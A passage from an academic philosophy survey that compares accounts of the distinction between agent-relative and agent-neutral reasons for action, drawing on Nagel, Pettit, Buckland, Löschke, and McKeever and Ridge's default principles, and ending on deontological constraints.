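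The weak step is from "only when" to "part of", because my ability may be only an enabler. In Dancy's example, I promised to do something, I was not under duress when I promised, I am able to do it, and there is no greater reason not to. Only the promise counts in favour of doing it, and the other three are enablers. This reply also helps with the first argument, because my ability to reach y is a fact about me that explains why the reason is mine.

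Rønnow-Rasmussen calls this by far the most promising defence he knows, but he has two doubts about it. One concerns what he calls complete reasons. He thinks all the relevant facts at a given moment may together make up a single reason, to which each contributes equally. Such a reason would have no separate enablers and would always mention the agent. This may be true, but the distinction was meant for ordinary *pro tanto* reasons, such as that a joke is funny, and it can still sort those.

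His other doubt is that the line between reasons and enablers may depend on what we want to emphasise when we explain ourselves. Dancy himself allows that an ability can be both a reason and its own enabler. If the line shifts with emphasis, a reason's classification could shift too. However, Pettit's account doesn't need enablers here, because every reason requires ability and we can agree to ignore references to it. Rønnow-Rasmussen objects that all reasons would still be relative, but this is true only on his definition, and an amended definition can separate (a) from (b).

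### Buckland's answer

Buckland (2016), in *Normative Reasons Qua Facts and the Agent-Neutral/Relative Dichotomy*, answers Rønnow-Rasmussen in the journal that published the original argument. He says that every reason does refer to its owner, but only in what it requires. We can see this by writing out the two kinds of reason:

- For every x and y, that x's daughter y is drowning is a reason for x to help y.
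- For every x and y, that a person y is drowning is a reason for x to help y.

The x appears at the end of both sentences, since somebody has to do the helping, but it also appears in the reason only in the first. Nagel ignored the p at the end of his formula on the same ground. Buckland also says that if nobody could have reached his daughter, there would still have been a reason for anyone to help her, which is part of why we would call her death a tragedy. Those who think we have reasons to do only what we are able to do will reject this, but his main point doesn't depend on it.

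Buckland also accepts that "my daughter is drowning" and "Jamie Buckland's daughter is drowning" describe the same state of affairs. He denies that agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons are two kinds of fact. The same state of affairs can be a relative reason for the father and a neutral reason for a bystander, because only the father has a special relation to it. The pronoun "my" marks this relation, which he thinks can be explained without first-personal facts.

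He reports a further objection, which Rønnow-Rasmussen made in 2012. Suppose Rønnow-Rasmussen's dog, Buster, is drowning. Rønnow-Rasmussen can say "my dog is drowning", "Buster is drowning" or "a dog is drowning". If the difference between the first statement and the others matters, it should be possible for one of them to be a stronger reason for him than the rest, and he can't see how it could be. On this objection, the distinction is trivial because it is only a difference in how we describe the world.

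Buckland replies that a formal distinction can't tell us how strong reasons are. In 1798 William Godwin asked, "What magic is there in the pronoun 'my'", and concluded there was none. Bernard Williams later thought the pronoun made all the difference. To disagree about this, they first had to identify the reasons in question. Comparing the owner with a second person also helps. The three descriptions may be equally good for Buster's owner, but a neighbour on the bank can truly say only the last two. The pronoun marks a difference between the owner and the neighbour, so we shouldn't expect to find it by comparing only the owner's descriptions.

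Buckland's answer has two problems. First, a father whose daughter is drowning has both the bystander's reason and a special one. If both reasons are the same state of affairs, that state of affairs must be both neutral and relative for him. Buckland can say that the two reasons pick out different features of it, that a child is in danger and that she is his. But then we have to ask whether being his daughter and being Jamie Buckland's daughter are the same feature, and Ridge's objection applies again. Second, Buckland's two sentences begin with "for every x". They are universal principles without exceptions, like Nagel's, so holists will reject them for the same reason they reject his.

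## Sorting reasons by the standpoint from which they can be recognised

A third approach sorts reasons by the standpoint from which people can recognise them. Unlike Nagel's formula, it is available to holists, and unlike Pettit's account, it doesn't depend on a disputed view about facts. People take up a more objective standpoint when they step back from their own lives, with their particular interests and attachments, and see themselves as one person among many. On this account, a reason is agent-neutral if people can recognise it from a suitably objective standpoint, and agent-relative if they can't. A headache seems to give a reason that anyone can recognise from such a standpoint, while an ambition to play the piano may give a reason that makes sense only from the pianist's own standpoint.

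Holists can accept this account because it does not mention principles. It also does not depend on whether "a beer would please me" and "a beer would please MR" state the same fact. The difficulty is saying what a suitably objective standpoint is and what people can recognise from it.

### Dancy's reading of Nagel

The account comes from a reading of Nagel. In a passage from *Moral Reasons* (1993) that Ridge quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy attributes three kinds of reason to Nagel. Some are stubbornly subjective, such as a diner's reasons for choosing one dish from a menu. The rest are objective and divide into agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons. We can recognise both from some distance, "as we shave peculiarities from our perspective", but the relative ones are less objective. From far enough away, Dancy says, we can recognise only that a man finds his lifelong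 projects important, not their importance.

Nagel invites this reading with his metaphor of a view from nowhere, and in his 1979 lectures he uses standpoints to explain why there are relative reasons. If I have a bad headache, Nagel says, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If I badly want to become a first-rate pianist, my reason to practise may be just as strong, but other people have little or no reason to care whether I do. His explanation, which he admits is rough, is that we don't choose to mind pain, but we do adopt most of our ambitions, which have value only from the perspective of the person who adopted them.

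He treats constraints in a similar way. After a crash on a lonely road, a driver needs a car to get his badly injured friends to hospital. The only person who could lend him one has locked herself in her bathroom, and she might tell him where the keys are if he twisted her small grandchild's arm. From outside, it looks better for him to twist it, since that is a much smaller evil than his friends not getting to hospital. But from his own point of view as the one acting, the child's pain weighs more than the greater evil, because he would be aiming at it.

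In these passages Nagel is explaining relative reasons, which he has already defined by their reference to the person who has them. In the lectures, both relative and neutral reasons count as objective, and he treats reasons that outsiders can't share at all as a separate category. He doesn't think it irrational to want to run twenty-six miles without stopping, but he says that the runners' reasons make sense only within a system of values completely alien to him. If relative reasons were simply those that outsiders can't recognise, the runners' reasons ought to be his central example, but he treats them as a leftover that an objective view has to tolerate.

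The pianist's reasons are different. Nagel thinks an outsider can acknowledge that they are valid, not just that practice seems important to the pianist, but can't accept them as his own. This suggests a better version of the account, on which a reason is neutral if people would accept it as their own from the objective standpoint, and relative if they could only recognise it as somebody else's. But someone who has set aside everything particular about himself can accept a reason as his own only if it is a reason for anybody, so this test is the same as Parfit's and the standpoint adds nothing to it.

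### The argument from solipsism

Nagel once believed that purely relative reasons can't be recognised from the impersonal standpoint. This was the main conclusion of *The Possibility of Altruism*, and Ridge points out that Nagel could have skipped most of the book's argument if he had made this conclusion true by definition. The order of the chapters supports Ridge, since Nagel defines the two kinds of reason on page 91, in the chapter "Objective Reasons", eight pages before the start of the chapter on solipsism and the impersonal standpoint.

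Solipsism is the view that one's own mind is the only real one. Nagel argued that a person who accepts purely relative reasons is guilty of a practical version of it. The argument is intricate, but its main steps are these:

1. I am one person among others who are equally real. I can therefore think about myself in two ways: personally, as "me", and impersonally, as someone who happens to be in my situation.
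2. Whatever I think about my situation personally, I must be able to think impersonally about the person I am, with no loss of content. Otherwise I am treating myself as a different kind of being from everybody else.
3. When I judge that I have a reason, part of the content of my judgement is motivational, because I accept a justification for acting.
4. My impersonal judgement about the same reason must therefore have motivational content too. It must include accepting a justification for wanting the thing to happen, whoever I turn out to be.
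5. A purely relative reason can't supply this. If my pain matters only to me, I have no reason to care about it when I think of it as merely someone's pain.
6. So if I think that my reasons are purely relative, my personal view of myself comes apart from my impersonal one. Nagel calls this dissociation, and to avoid it I must accept that every reason I have is matched by a reason for everyone.

Korsgaard illustrates the idea with a familiar question, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Suppose I am tormenting a stranger and someone asks me this. I am meant to imagine a stranger tormenting me. I would resent this as well as dislike it, and in resenting it I would think that my tormentor had a reason to stop. To him, though, I am just some person or other. If I expect my reasons to count with him on that basis, I have to let other people's reasons count with me.

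Nicholas Sturgeon's reply, *Altruism, solipsism, and the objectivity of reasons* (1974), led Nagel to give up the argument. William Thomas says in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (2026) that the reply damaged what he calls the argument's semantic foundations, meaning its claims about how far people can express the same judgement about reasons in personal and in impersonal terms.

Steps 3 and 4 show why the argument depends so much on those claims. An egoist with a headache can judge impersonally that this person has a reason to take an aspirin, and he will say the same of anyone else with a headache. He seems to be treating himself as one person among many. The judgement moves him to act only in his own case, but he can reply that a judgement about somebody's reasons need only move the person whose reasons they are. To block this reply, Nagel needs the premise that anyone who judges impersonally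 that a reason exists accepts a justification himself. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, a critical study of Nagel among others, singles out this premise for re-examination. An egoist has no obvious reason to accept it, because it comes close to assuming that all reasons are neutral.

Nagel weakened his position in stages. In a postscript to the book, he said the argument showed only that every relative reason has a neutral counterpart, and that the relative reason might keep some independent force. Korsgaard illustrates this intermediate position with happiness. You and I may both have a reason to pursue my happiness, but I may have an additional or stronger one because it is mine. By the time of *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel thought that some relative reasons have no neutral counterpart. Someone's desire to climb Kilimanjaro may give her a good reason to climb it without giving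 anyone else a reason to help her.

Nagel had already dropped step 4 in his 1979 lectures. He says that if I judge something to have relative value, I am committed only to believing that someone has a reason to pursue it if it is related to him in the right way. I need not want him to get it. Nagel still holds that pain gives everyone a reason, but he no longer tries to show that people who deny this are inconsistent. He imagines a patient in a burns ward who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to take a painkiller, but asks how his groaning neighbour's pain could give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy, because pain is awful and the neighbour's pain is just as awful as the patient's. He is appealing to what is credible, and he admits that he finds the conclusion too obvious to support with anything more certain.

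Thomas tries to revive the stronger claim without the parts that Sturgeon attacked. He imagines an impersonal being that knows every fact, including what it is like to be each person, and controls what everyone does. The being would have no reason to make one person, A, favour A's interests over B's. Thomas concludes that if it then jumped into A's mind, it would learn nothing new in thinking "I am A", because it already knew that A feels like A. It would therefore gain no new reason to favour A.

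An egoist can accept that the being learns nothing. On his view, the being knew all along that A has a reason to promote A's interests. After the jump that reason applies to the being, because it is now A, just as a law it had read about would start to apply to it if it became a citizen. Thomas's argument succeeds only if everyone's reasons must also be reasons for the impersonal being, which the egoist denies.

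Other philosophers are pessimistic about the whole approach. Powell argues in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism* that any argument of this kind must fail, and Rachels (2002) calls egoism a wicked doctrine that is "wickedly hard to refute" in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*. Ridge, however, calls Nagel's argument ingenious and thinks Nagel may have abandoned it too soon.

### Ridge's objection to the account

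Even if Dancy misreads Nagel, the standpoint account might still be a good way to draw the distinction. Ridge's main objection is that it makes the clearest cases controversial. He holds that any acceptable account must at least classify egoist reasons as agent-relative without a long argument. On the standpoint account, they are agent-relative only if people can't recognise them from an objective standpoint, and philosophers have argued about whether they can for more than fifty years without settling it.

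There are good grounds for thinking that people can recognise agent-relative reasons from an objective standpoint. Nagel asks his audience to look from outside at someone about to put his hand on a hot stove, and to see whether they can avoid judging that this person has a reason not to. If they can't, they are recognising a reason of self-interest from that standpoint, and the account counts that reason as neutral. The same problem arises with the other test reasons. A stranger can see that a father has a special reason to save his own daughter, and that a person who promised to return a book has a reason to return it.

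A defender might say that the stranger is not being objective enough, and that these reasons could not be recognised from a more detached position. She would then have to describe that position and show that the reasons cannot be recognised from it. Philosophers disagree about what objectivity in practical matters is, and they would also disagree about what follows from any given conception of it. Ridge thinks this controversy would make the distinction virtually useless.

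On the standpoint account, an egoist and someone who still accepts Nagel's 1970 argument would classify the same reasons differently. The egoist thinks that everyone has reason to pursue their own welfare and that any clear-headed observer can recognise this, so he ought to call these reasons agent-neutral. His opponent thinks that they cannot be recognised from the impersonal standpoint, so she calls them agent-relative and concludes that nobody should accept them. With Nagel's formula, they can agree that the egoist's reasons are agent-relative and then argue about whether an impartial observer would recognise them.

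### Löschke on strength and existence

Ridge places Jörg Löschke's recent proposal in the same family. In *Agent-Relative Reasons and Normative Force* (2020), Löschke argues that a person's special relation to something affects how strong a reason is, but not whether it exists. On what he calls the Normative Force Interpretation, a reason is agent-relative if we can't understand its force for a person without referring to that person, and agent-neutral if its force doesn't depend on who the person is.

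Löschke arrives at this by rejecting the idea that a relative reason is one that applies only to a particular person. Suppose a man sees his son drowning. Everyone in the same circumstances is meant to share a neutral reason, so we have to say what the man's circumstances are. If we say only that he is standing by a lake and can see this boy drowning, everybody in those circumstances has a reason to save the boy. If we add that he is the boy's father, everybody in those circumstances still has the reason. Löschke concludes that the reason is neutral either way. A defender of Nagel's formula can avoid this result, since "A will save p's child" contains a free p however we describe the circumstances. But it is a difficulty for anyone who distinguishes neutral from relative reasons only by counting who has them.

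Suppose that the father on the bank has time to reach only one of two drowning girls, his daughter Anna and another girl who is equally far away. On Löschke's view, each girl's danger gives a reason to everyone who could help. The two reasons are equally strong for a passing stranger, but the father's relationship with Anna makes the reason to save her much stronger for him. He therefore ought to save her, and to accept more risk for her than a stranger would have to. This is the usual verdict, but Löschke reaches it with a single reason, which comes from Anna's predicament and is stronger for her father. He doesn't add a second reason that she is his daughter.

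Löschke also words his definition differently, saying that a reason is relative if its force can differ from agent to agent. On this wording, the stranger's reason to save Anna would be relative too, because her danger has more force for her father than for the stranger. Almost any child has somebody specially attached to her, so hardly any reason to help a child would be neutral. The first wording is better, because we can explain the force of the stranger's reason without mentioning the stranger.

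The hardest cases for this view are those in which other people seem to have no reason at all. Löschke accepts that if a stranger's project is to run a marathon, everybody has some reason to help her finish it. If she can't afford the running shoes she desperately needs, he thinks I have a reason to buy them for her, though other reasons easily outweigh it. Similarly, he thinks that although you can't keep my promise for me, my reason to keep it and your reason to help me keep it are both reasons to bring about a situation in which I keep it, and mine is stronger. Nagel would resist at least the claim about the marathon, since he thinks a personal ambition gives other people a reason mainly through the pleasure of achieving it and the pain of failing.

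Löschke thinks an advantage of his view is that he can explain why constraints have limits. If my reason not to kill and my reason to save lives differ only in force, saving enough lives can outweigh even a very strong reason not to kill. He thinks this is harder to explain if the two reasons differ in kind. But reasons of different kinds can compete. A strong neutral reason to help an injured cyclist outweighs a weak relative reason to bring a promised salad, and we can explain this without a special theory.

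In a companion paper, Löschke (2020) explains where the extra strength comes from. He assumes that all value is agent-neutral, so Anna's life has the same value from everyone's standpoint. Some ways of responding to that value are appropriate, and a father's care for her is presumably one of them. An appropriate response to something valuable is itself valuable, and this value is also agent-neutral. When the father saves Anna, he responds both to her value and to the value of his own response to her. The stranger has no such response of her own, which would explain why the same danger gives the father a stronger reason to act. One worry is that this account has the father attending to the wrong thing, since he would naturally say that he jumped in for Anna's sake, not for the sake of his care for her. Löschke could answer that he is explaining why the reason is strong, and that the father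 needn't think about the explanation as he jumps.

### Whether Löschke's view belongs under this heading

Ridge calls this a perspective-based view because of Löschke's own remarks about perspective. Löschke says, for example, that his interpretation fits the idea that relative reasons "stem from the first-person perspective of agents". However, his definition does not concern the standpoint from which people can recognise a reason. The stranger on the bank can recognise that Anna's father has a reason to save her and that it is stronger than the stranger's own.

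The strength of the father's reason doesn't depend on how things look to him either. Löschke insists that a father who feels no urge to save his son still has a duty to save him, and deserves criticism because he isn't moved. The reason is stronger because of the relationship, which is a fact about the father and the child that anyone can know. Löschke's definition therefore has more in common with Nagel's and Pettit's, which also make a reason agent-relative when it involves a reference to the agent that we can't remove, although they place that reference in the description of the reason and he places it in the explanation of the reason's force. His companion view, on which each person responds to the value of *her own* responses, contains the same reference, so stating it as a general principle would require a free-agent variable.

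Since Löschke's definition doesn't involve an objective standpoint, it escapes the dispute about what people could see from one. But it has a similar problem with egoism. On his view, every relative reason one person has is also a weaker reason for others, whereas an egoist thinks that Smith's welfare gives Smith a reason but gives Jones none. So either the egoist's reasons are not relative, and the account fails the minimum test, or reasons of the kind he believes in can't exist, and the definition alone rules out egoism. Löschke could say that Smith's welfare is a reason for Jones with a force of zero. But a consideration that doesn't count at all in favour of an act is not a reason for it, so this would amount to saying that the reason applies only to Smith, which is the account of relative reasons that Löschke set out to replace.

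## Principles that allow for exceptions: a repair of the first account

Holists cannot use Nagel's formula because it implies that a description gives a reason every time it applies. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ridge keeps Nagel's idea of looking at the principle behind a reason, but replaces the exceptionless principles with weaker ones called *default principles*, which he and Sean McKeever had developed in *Principled Ethics* (2006).

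A true principle about reasons has to allow for defeaters. We could try to list them, saying for example that an act's giving pleasure is a reason to do it unless the pleasure is sadistic, depraved, and so on. Particularists will answer that nobody can tell when such a list is complete, because nobody has considered every possible situation. Even if an infinitely long generalisation covered every case, they would deny that it was a principle, because it would not explain anything.

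McKeever and Ridge quantify over defeaters instead of listing them. We can say that nobody is in the house without naming all the people who are elsewhere, and in the same way a principle can require that there be no defeaters without naming any. Ridge's main example, slightly reworded, is this:

- *Anyone's Pleasure.* Take any person p, any act x and any fact F. Suppose that F is the fact that p's doing x would promote pleasure, and that nothing else about the situation explains why F is no reason for p to do x. Then F is a reason for p to do x.

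In the earlier example, a father would enjoy a kiss on the cheek from his son. Nothing about the situation explains why the father's pleasure would be no reason to kiss him, so it is a reason. If the father would enjoy a snuff film, the depravity of the pleasure explains why it is no reason to watch one. The principle's condition is not met in that case, so the principle implies nothing about the film. For a holist, the film is a counterexample to Nagel's version but not to this one.

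Holists can accept a principle this modest. It allows for indefinitely many kinds of reason, each with indefinitely many defeaters, and it doesn't imply that people need principles to think morally, a claim Dancy rejects. Schroeder (2007), in *A Matter of Principle*, argues that holism is consistent even with exceptionless generalisations, since these could specify when a feature is a reason, when it is not, and when it is a reason against. He thinks Dancy is really attacking the explanatory claim that nothing could be a reason unless some feature were a reason in its own right, whatever the circumstances. One can accept *Anyone's Pleasure* without believing that claim.

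In the book, default principles are one stage of a longer argument against particularism. McKeever and Ridge assume that moral knowledge is possible, argue that it requires default principles, and then argue that there are finitely many reasons and that the exception clauses can be removed. Schroeder doubts that moral knowledge requires such principles, because people often reach justified general conclusions from limited evidence without them. But a particularist can reject the whole argument and still use default principles to sort reasons into agent-neutral and agent-relative.

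### The revised definition

The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Principled Ethics* quotes the book's version of the pleasure principle, which mentions acts and facts but has no letter for the agent. Ridge needs that letter here, because the question is whether the reason refers back to the person who has it. He compares *Anyone's Pleasure* with a second principle:

- *Own Pleasure.* This is the same, except that F is the fact that p's doing x would promote p's pleasure.

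Both principles mention p's doing x, but every reason involves this trivial reference to the agent. Only *Own Pleasure* also mentions p's pleasure. On Ridge's revised definition, a reason is agent-relative if the statement of the reason in its default principle contains a non-trivial free-agent variable, and agent-neutral otherwise. The utilitarian's reasons are therefore neutral and the egoist's relative, as the minimum test requires.

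A reference to the agent is trivial if it comes from the general idea of a reason for action. Being present in every reason isn't enough. An egoist thinks that every reason mentions the agent's own welfare, so his reasons would then count as neutral, but that reference comes from his theory about which reasons there are. *Turning on Default Reasons* (McKeever and Ridge 2007) draws a distinction that helps here. A *global enabler* is a fact that must hold before there can be any reason for action, such as the fact that the person can do the act. A *local enabler* matters only to reasons of a particular kind.

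The same fact can be stated with or without a pronoun. This was a serious problem for Pettit, but it matters little here because, as with Nagel's formula, a principle that each person has reason to please himself needs the variable, whichever words he uses to state his own reason.

The definition can also handle Broome's chocolate example, in which the reason to eat the chocolate is that doing so would benefit whoever ate it. Ridge's principles are about p's doing x, and when p eats the chocolate, the person who benefits must be p. If "whoever does it" counts as another way of referring to p, as seems reasonable, the reason is agent-relative.

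### One fact under two principles

Ridge writes as if each reason had a single default principle behind it. But if a beer would please him, it would also please someone, so the same fact seems to fall under both *Anyone's Pleasure* and *Own Pleasure*. It isn't obvious which principle should determine whether his reason is neutral or relative.

We could reply that there are two facts here, that the beer would please someone and that it would please him in particular. But this makes the utilitarian's reason strangely abstract. When she passes a thirsty guest a beer, her reason seems to be that he would enjoy it, not that there would be some pleasure somewhere. If specific facts like this can fall under *Anyone's Pleasure*, the overlap remains.

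A better reply is that the classification depends on which principle makes the fact a reason. In a passage quoted by Buckland, Skorupski says that egoists can accept a neutral principle, but only so far as it follows from the relative principle they endorse. Similarly, a utilitarian can accept that people have reason to please themselves, because their own pleasure is pleasure. The egoist treats *Own Pleasure* as basic and the utilitarian treats *Anyone's Pleasure* as basic, so they will classify the reason to drink the beer differently. They should, because they disagree about why it is a reason.

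To find out which principle applies, we can suppose that the beer would please a stranger just as much and that everything else is the same. If Ridge would have as much reason to give the stranger the beer as to drink it, his reason to drink it is neutral. If he would have no reason to give it away, his reason is relative. If he would have some reason but less, the same fact gives him both a neutral reason and a relative one. So we are classifying a fact together with the principle under which it counts as a reason.

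Allowing exceptions makes it harder to say which principle is basic. An egoist has to reject Nagel's principle that everyone has reason to promote whatever will make someone happy, because a stranger's happiness is a counterexample. But he can accept *Anyone's Pleasure*. If an act would please only a stranger, he can treat whose pleasure it is as another feature of the situation, one that explains why the pleasure is no reason for him. His whole theory could then be that the reason is always that an act would give pleasure, and that the pleasure's being his own is an enabler. This statement of the reason contains no p, except trivially, so the egoist's reason counts as agent-neutral.

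The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notices a similar problem in the book. McKeever and Ridge describe a theory on which the fact that an act would give pleasure is a reason if and only if the pleasure is not sadistic. The reviewer compares it with a theory on which the reason is that the act would give *non-sadistic* pleasure. The two theories agree about every case, and it is hard to see how anyone would choose between them. Neither theory mentions the agent, so the choice doesn't affect whether the reasons are relative, whereas with egoism the same kind of choice determines whether they are.

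Counting references to the agent in local enablers too might catch the disguised egoist, but it could also make many ordinary neutral reasons relative. Suppose a neighbour's need is a reason for anyone to help her, except a person she has told to keep away. This defeater refers to the agent. McKeever and Ridge argue that needing an enabler and being open to defeat are equivalent, because the absence of a defeater is itself an enabler. If they are right, the neighbour's need would give people only relative reasons.

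The definition therefore requires us to judge which consideration really favours the act. In *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles*, Väyrynen calls whatever explains why something is a reason the *normative basis* of that reason. The fact that a remark is a lie might count against it because lies undermine trust, or because the listener has a right to the truth. These explanations have different implications for which lies are harmless, for example in a board game where all the players expect to be deceived. For an egoist, pleasure counts because it is his own, so his reason is relative even if he calls the ownership an enabler. The neighbour's need counts because she is in trouble, and her telling someone to keep away only cancels the reason it gives.

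Holists can make this judgement, since they separate the facts that favour an act from those that merely enable others to favour it. But we can't tell the answer from the form of the principle, as we could with Nagel's. According to Schroeder, McKeever and Ridge deliberately set aside the question whether principles explain why their instances are true. Anyone who uses default principles to sort reasons has to return to it.

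### The objection that every default principle is true

Ridge also considers the objection that default principles are all true whatever we put into them, which would make them worthless. He illustrates it with an absurd principle about wrongness:

- *Leap Year.* Suppose that an act would take place in a leap year, that nothing else about the situation explains why this is no moral reason against it, and that the reasons in its favour don't explain why it escapes being wrong on this ground. Then it is wrong because it would take place in a leap year.

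The argument that *Leap Year* is true goes as follows:

1. A principle of the form "if … then" is false only if there is a possible case in which its conditions hold and its conclusion doesn't.
2. No act could be wrong because it takes place in a leap year, so the conclusion of *Leap Year* never holds. To show that the principle is false, we therefore need a case in which all its conditions hold.
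3. Moral facts are not arbitrary. Whenever some fact is not a moral reason, there is an explanation of why it isn't.
4. It is therefore never true that nothing explains why the leap year is no reason. The conditions never all hold, and *Leap Year* is true.

Ridge accepts the third step. He points out that even someone who thinks morality depends on God's arbitrary will can explain moral differences by differences in what God wills. But he argues that the fourth step doesn't follow, because the principles refer to a *feature of the situation*, and not every explanation is one. A feature of a situation must be a contingent fact, one that could have been otherwise. Necessary facts apply equally to all situations, so they are not features of any particular one.

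Perhaps the fact that it is a leap year is no reason against an act because a fact of that kind could never be a reason, or because only facts about welfare or respect for people can be moral reasons. Either explanation, if correct, is a necessary truth, so no feature of the situation explains why the leap year is no reason. We can then find acts that meet all of *Leap Year*'s conditions and are not wrong on this ground, so the principle is false. *Anyone's Pleasure* can't be refuted in this way, because when a friend's pleasure is no reason to phone him, a contingent fact explains why, such as that he would be enjoying the caller's misfortune.

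The reply is sound if a leap year could never be a reason. In a note to his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ridge says he and McKeever defended this assumption at length in their book. But some particularists reject it. McKeever and Ridge quote Margaret Little's view that, given a rich enough story, any feature may matter morally, "from shoelace colour to the day of the week". If leap years can matter in some stories, then whenever a leap year is not a reason, some contingent difference from those stories can explain why. *Leap Year* would then have no false instances. Ridge concedes that things would be very different if a leap year were sometimes a reason.

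Dancy's position is less clear. He says that there is no limit to the number of properties that can be important, but this doesn't mean that every property can be, just as there is no limit to the number of even numbers but seven is not one of them. Dancy, unlike Little, could therefore accept Ridge's reply.

This is awkward, but only a limited problem, for a definition that Ridge meant radical particularists to be able to use. Väyrynen objects that a clause such as "unless something prevents it" doesn't specify what can prevent a fact from being a reason, so it can't explain exceptions or help anyone recognise them. That is a good objection to building a moral theory out of such principles, but to sort reasons into agent-neutral and agent-relative, we only need to know which consideration favours the act and whether it refers back to the agent. Even if Little finds default principles empty,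 she can identify that consideration in a particular case.

### Whether expected happiness makes reasons relative

Some utilitarians think that people ought to produce as much happiness as possible. Others think that people ought to maximise *expected* happiness, which we calculate by multiplying the happiness in each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. Ridge points out that the second view seems to give people agent-relative reasons, even though the two look like versions of the same impartial theory.

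Suppose that two doctors, Ann and Ben, could each treat a certain patient. The standard drug is sure to give her 6 units of happiness. A new drug would give her 10 if she lacks a certain gene and none if she has it. On Ann's evidence, there is an 80% chance that the patient lacks the gene, so the new drug has an expected value of 8. On Ben's evidence, the chance is 50%, so the expected value is 5. Ann therefore has more reason to give the new drug, and Ben has more reason to give the standard one. A principle that covers both doctors has to mention the expected happiness given *p's* evidence, and this reference to p doesn't look trivial.

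Ridge sees no obvious way to avoid this result, either on his own definition or on Nagel's, Parfit's or Pettit's. He suggests the result may even be illuminating. Perhaps happiness is an agent-neutral good, even though our reasons to promote it are agent-relative because they depend on what each of us expects. This would count against Scanlon's view that a claim about something's value just indicates that people have certain reasons.

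The result reflects a real difference between the doctors, but it looks more like a fault in the definition than a discovery about utilitarianism. Ann and Ben would agree about which drug to give if they pooled their evidence, whereas two egoists who pooled everything they knew would each still want the last chocolate. An egoist's reason refers to him because his interests have a special importance for him, but Ann's refers to her only because she doesn't know everything. A distinction that groups her with the egoists does little to explain the conflict between self-interest and benevolence.

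It may also be possible to avoid the result. If reasons by their nature depend on the evidence of the person who has them, the reference to Ann's evidence is trivial and her reason is neutral. If reasons don't depend on evidence at all, the patient's genes settle which drug both doctors have reason to give, and expected happiness only determines what it would be sensible to do while they are ignorant. The reasons are relative only on a view between these, on which they depend on evidence but not because of what a reason is. Philosophers disagree about which view is right, so the classification of a common form of utilitarianism depends on a controversy, and the minimum test was supposed to prevent that.

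### The four accounts compared

Ridge's definition makes reasons (c) and (d) agent-relative, because F contains a non-trivial p in both. For (c), F is the fact that p's doing x would save p's child, and for (d) it is the fact that p promised to do x. If someone made the promise at gunpoint, the threat can explain why the promise gives no reason, so holists don't have to deny the principle. Reason (e), that an act would be a violent assault, raises a separate question about promoting.

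| | Nagel's exceptionless principles | Pettit's full statement of the reason | Recognition from an objective standpoint | Ridge's default principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(a)** It would give someone pleasure | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral | Neutral |
| **(b)** It would give me pleasure | Relative | Relative, unless a name can replace "me" | Disputed | Relative |
| **(c)** The drowning child is my daughter | Relative | Relative, unless a name can replace "my" | Disputed | Relative |
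| **(d)** I promised to do it | Relative | Relative, unless a name can replace "I" | Disputed | Relative |
| **Main difficulty** | Holists reject the principles | Many philosophers think a name states the same fact | People disagree about what can be recognised from there | We must first judge which consideration favours the act |

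## Whether agent-neutral reasons are reasons to promote something

The last of the five test reasons, (e), is that an act would be a violent assault. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ridge gives it a default principle, on which the fact that an act would be a violent assault is a reason not to do it unless some other feature of the situation explains why it is not a reason. That fact does not refer to the person deciding, apart from the trivial reference that every reason involves, so the reason is agent-neutral on his definition, although most philosophers call it agent-relative.

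Five hired gunmen are each about to kill an innocent person, and Maria can stop them only by killing a sixth innocent person herself. If a principle like Ridge's covers killing, the fact that Maria would be killing an innocent person is a reason for her not to do it, and the same kind of fact is a reason for each gunman not to shoot. But this principle gives Maria no reason to reduce the number of killings. She may well have such a reason, though Ridge points out that it would come from a different principle and might be less weighty.

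Philosophers who call the reason not to kill agent-relative do so because of the aim it gives people. If it gave everyone the aim of minimizing killings, Maria ought to kill one person to stop five killings, and most people think she ought not to. So the reason must give each person the separate aim of not killing, which makes it agent-relative by Parfit's test.

A prohibition on killing that holds even in Maria's case is a constraint. Ridge finds no reference to the agent in the fact that counts against killing. His opponents focus on what people should aim at, and they have to mention Maria to explain why she should not kill.

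### Why constraints are usually called relative

The debate has long been tied to the contrast between consequentialism and deontology. In its simplest form, consequentialism holds that the right act is the one with the best outcome, judged impersonally. Deontological theories include constraints and special duties, such as those of parents and promisers. In *On Defending Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling (1998) explain why defenders of constraints find it hard to argue with consequentialists on consequentialist terms.

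Suppose a deontologist says that Maria would fail to respect the person she killed. The consequentialist can agree that disrespect is very bad, and then ask about a case in which treating one person disrespectfully would prevent two others from being treated that way. The consequentialist concludes that it would be right to treat the one person disrespectfully, because two instances of something bad are worse than one. She can do the same with any other value a deontologist proposes. McNaughton and Rawling call this the "consequentialist vacuum cleaner".

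The argument works against anyone who bases constraints on an impersonal value that people ought to promote. But it doesn't show that constraints are agent-relative, because a reason against killing might not be based on promoting anything. McNaughton and Rawling themselves believe this, following W. D. Ross, who held that what is right is largely independent of what is good.

They still count constraints as relative because they assume that a neutral reason to do something is a reason to increase the amount of it that gets done. In their example, Lee insures 73 Hatfield Street simply because it is her house, which is a relative reason. If her reason were neutral, it would ultimately have to rest on the thought that everyone should insure their own houses. She should then leave hers uninsured, other things being equal, in the unlikely event that doing so would mean more people insured theirs.

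In 1991 they had turned this way of thinking into a formal test, which Hammerton describes as the most influential in the literature. The first step is to rewrite every moral rule as a rule about what each person must ensure. The rule against killing innocent people and the rule that everyone should minimise such killings become:

- ∀p (p must ensure that [p does not kill innocent people])
- ∀p (p must ensure that [nobody kills innocent people])

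A rule is agent-relative if the square brackets contain a p that we can't eliminate, and agent-neutral otherwise. Like the word "essential" in Nagel's later definition, this requirement excludes unnecessary mentions of the agent, such as the second p in "p must ensure that [p ensures that nobody kills innocent people]".

The test classifies constraints in the usual way, largely because its first step rewrites them as instructions to ensure something. "Do not kill" doesn't mention any state of affairs, but the rewritten instruction must specify what each person is to ensure. To get the right answer in Maria's case, we have to specify that *she* does not kill.

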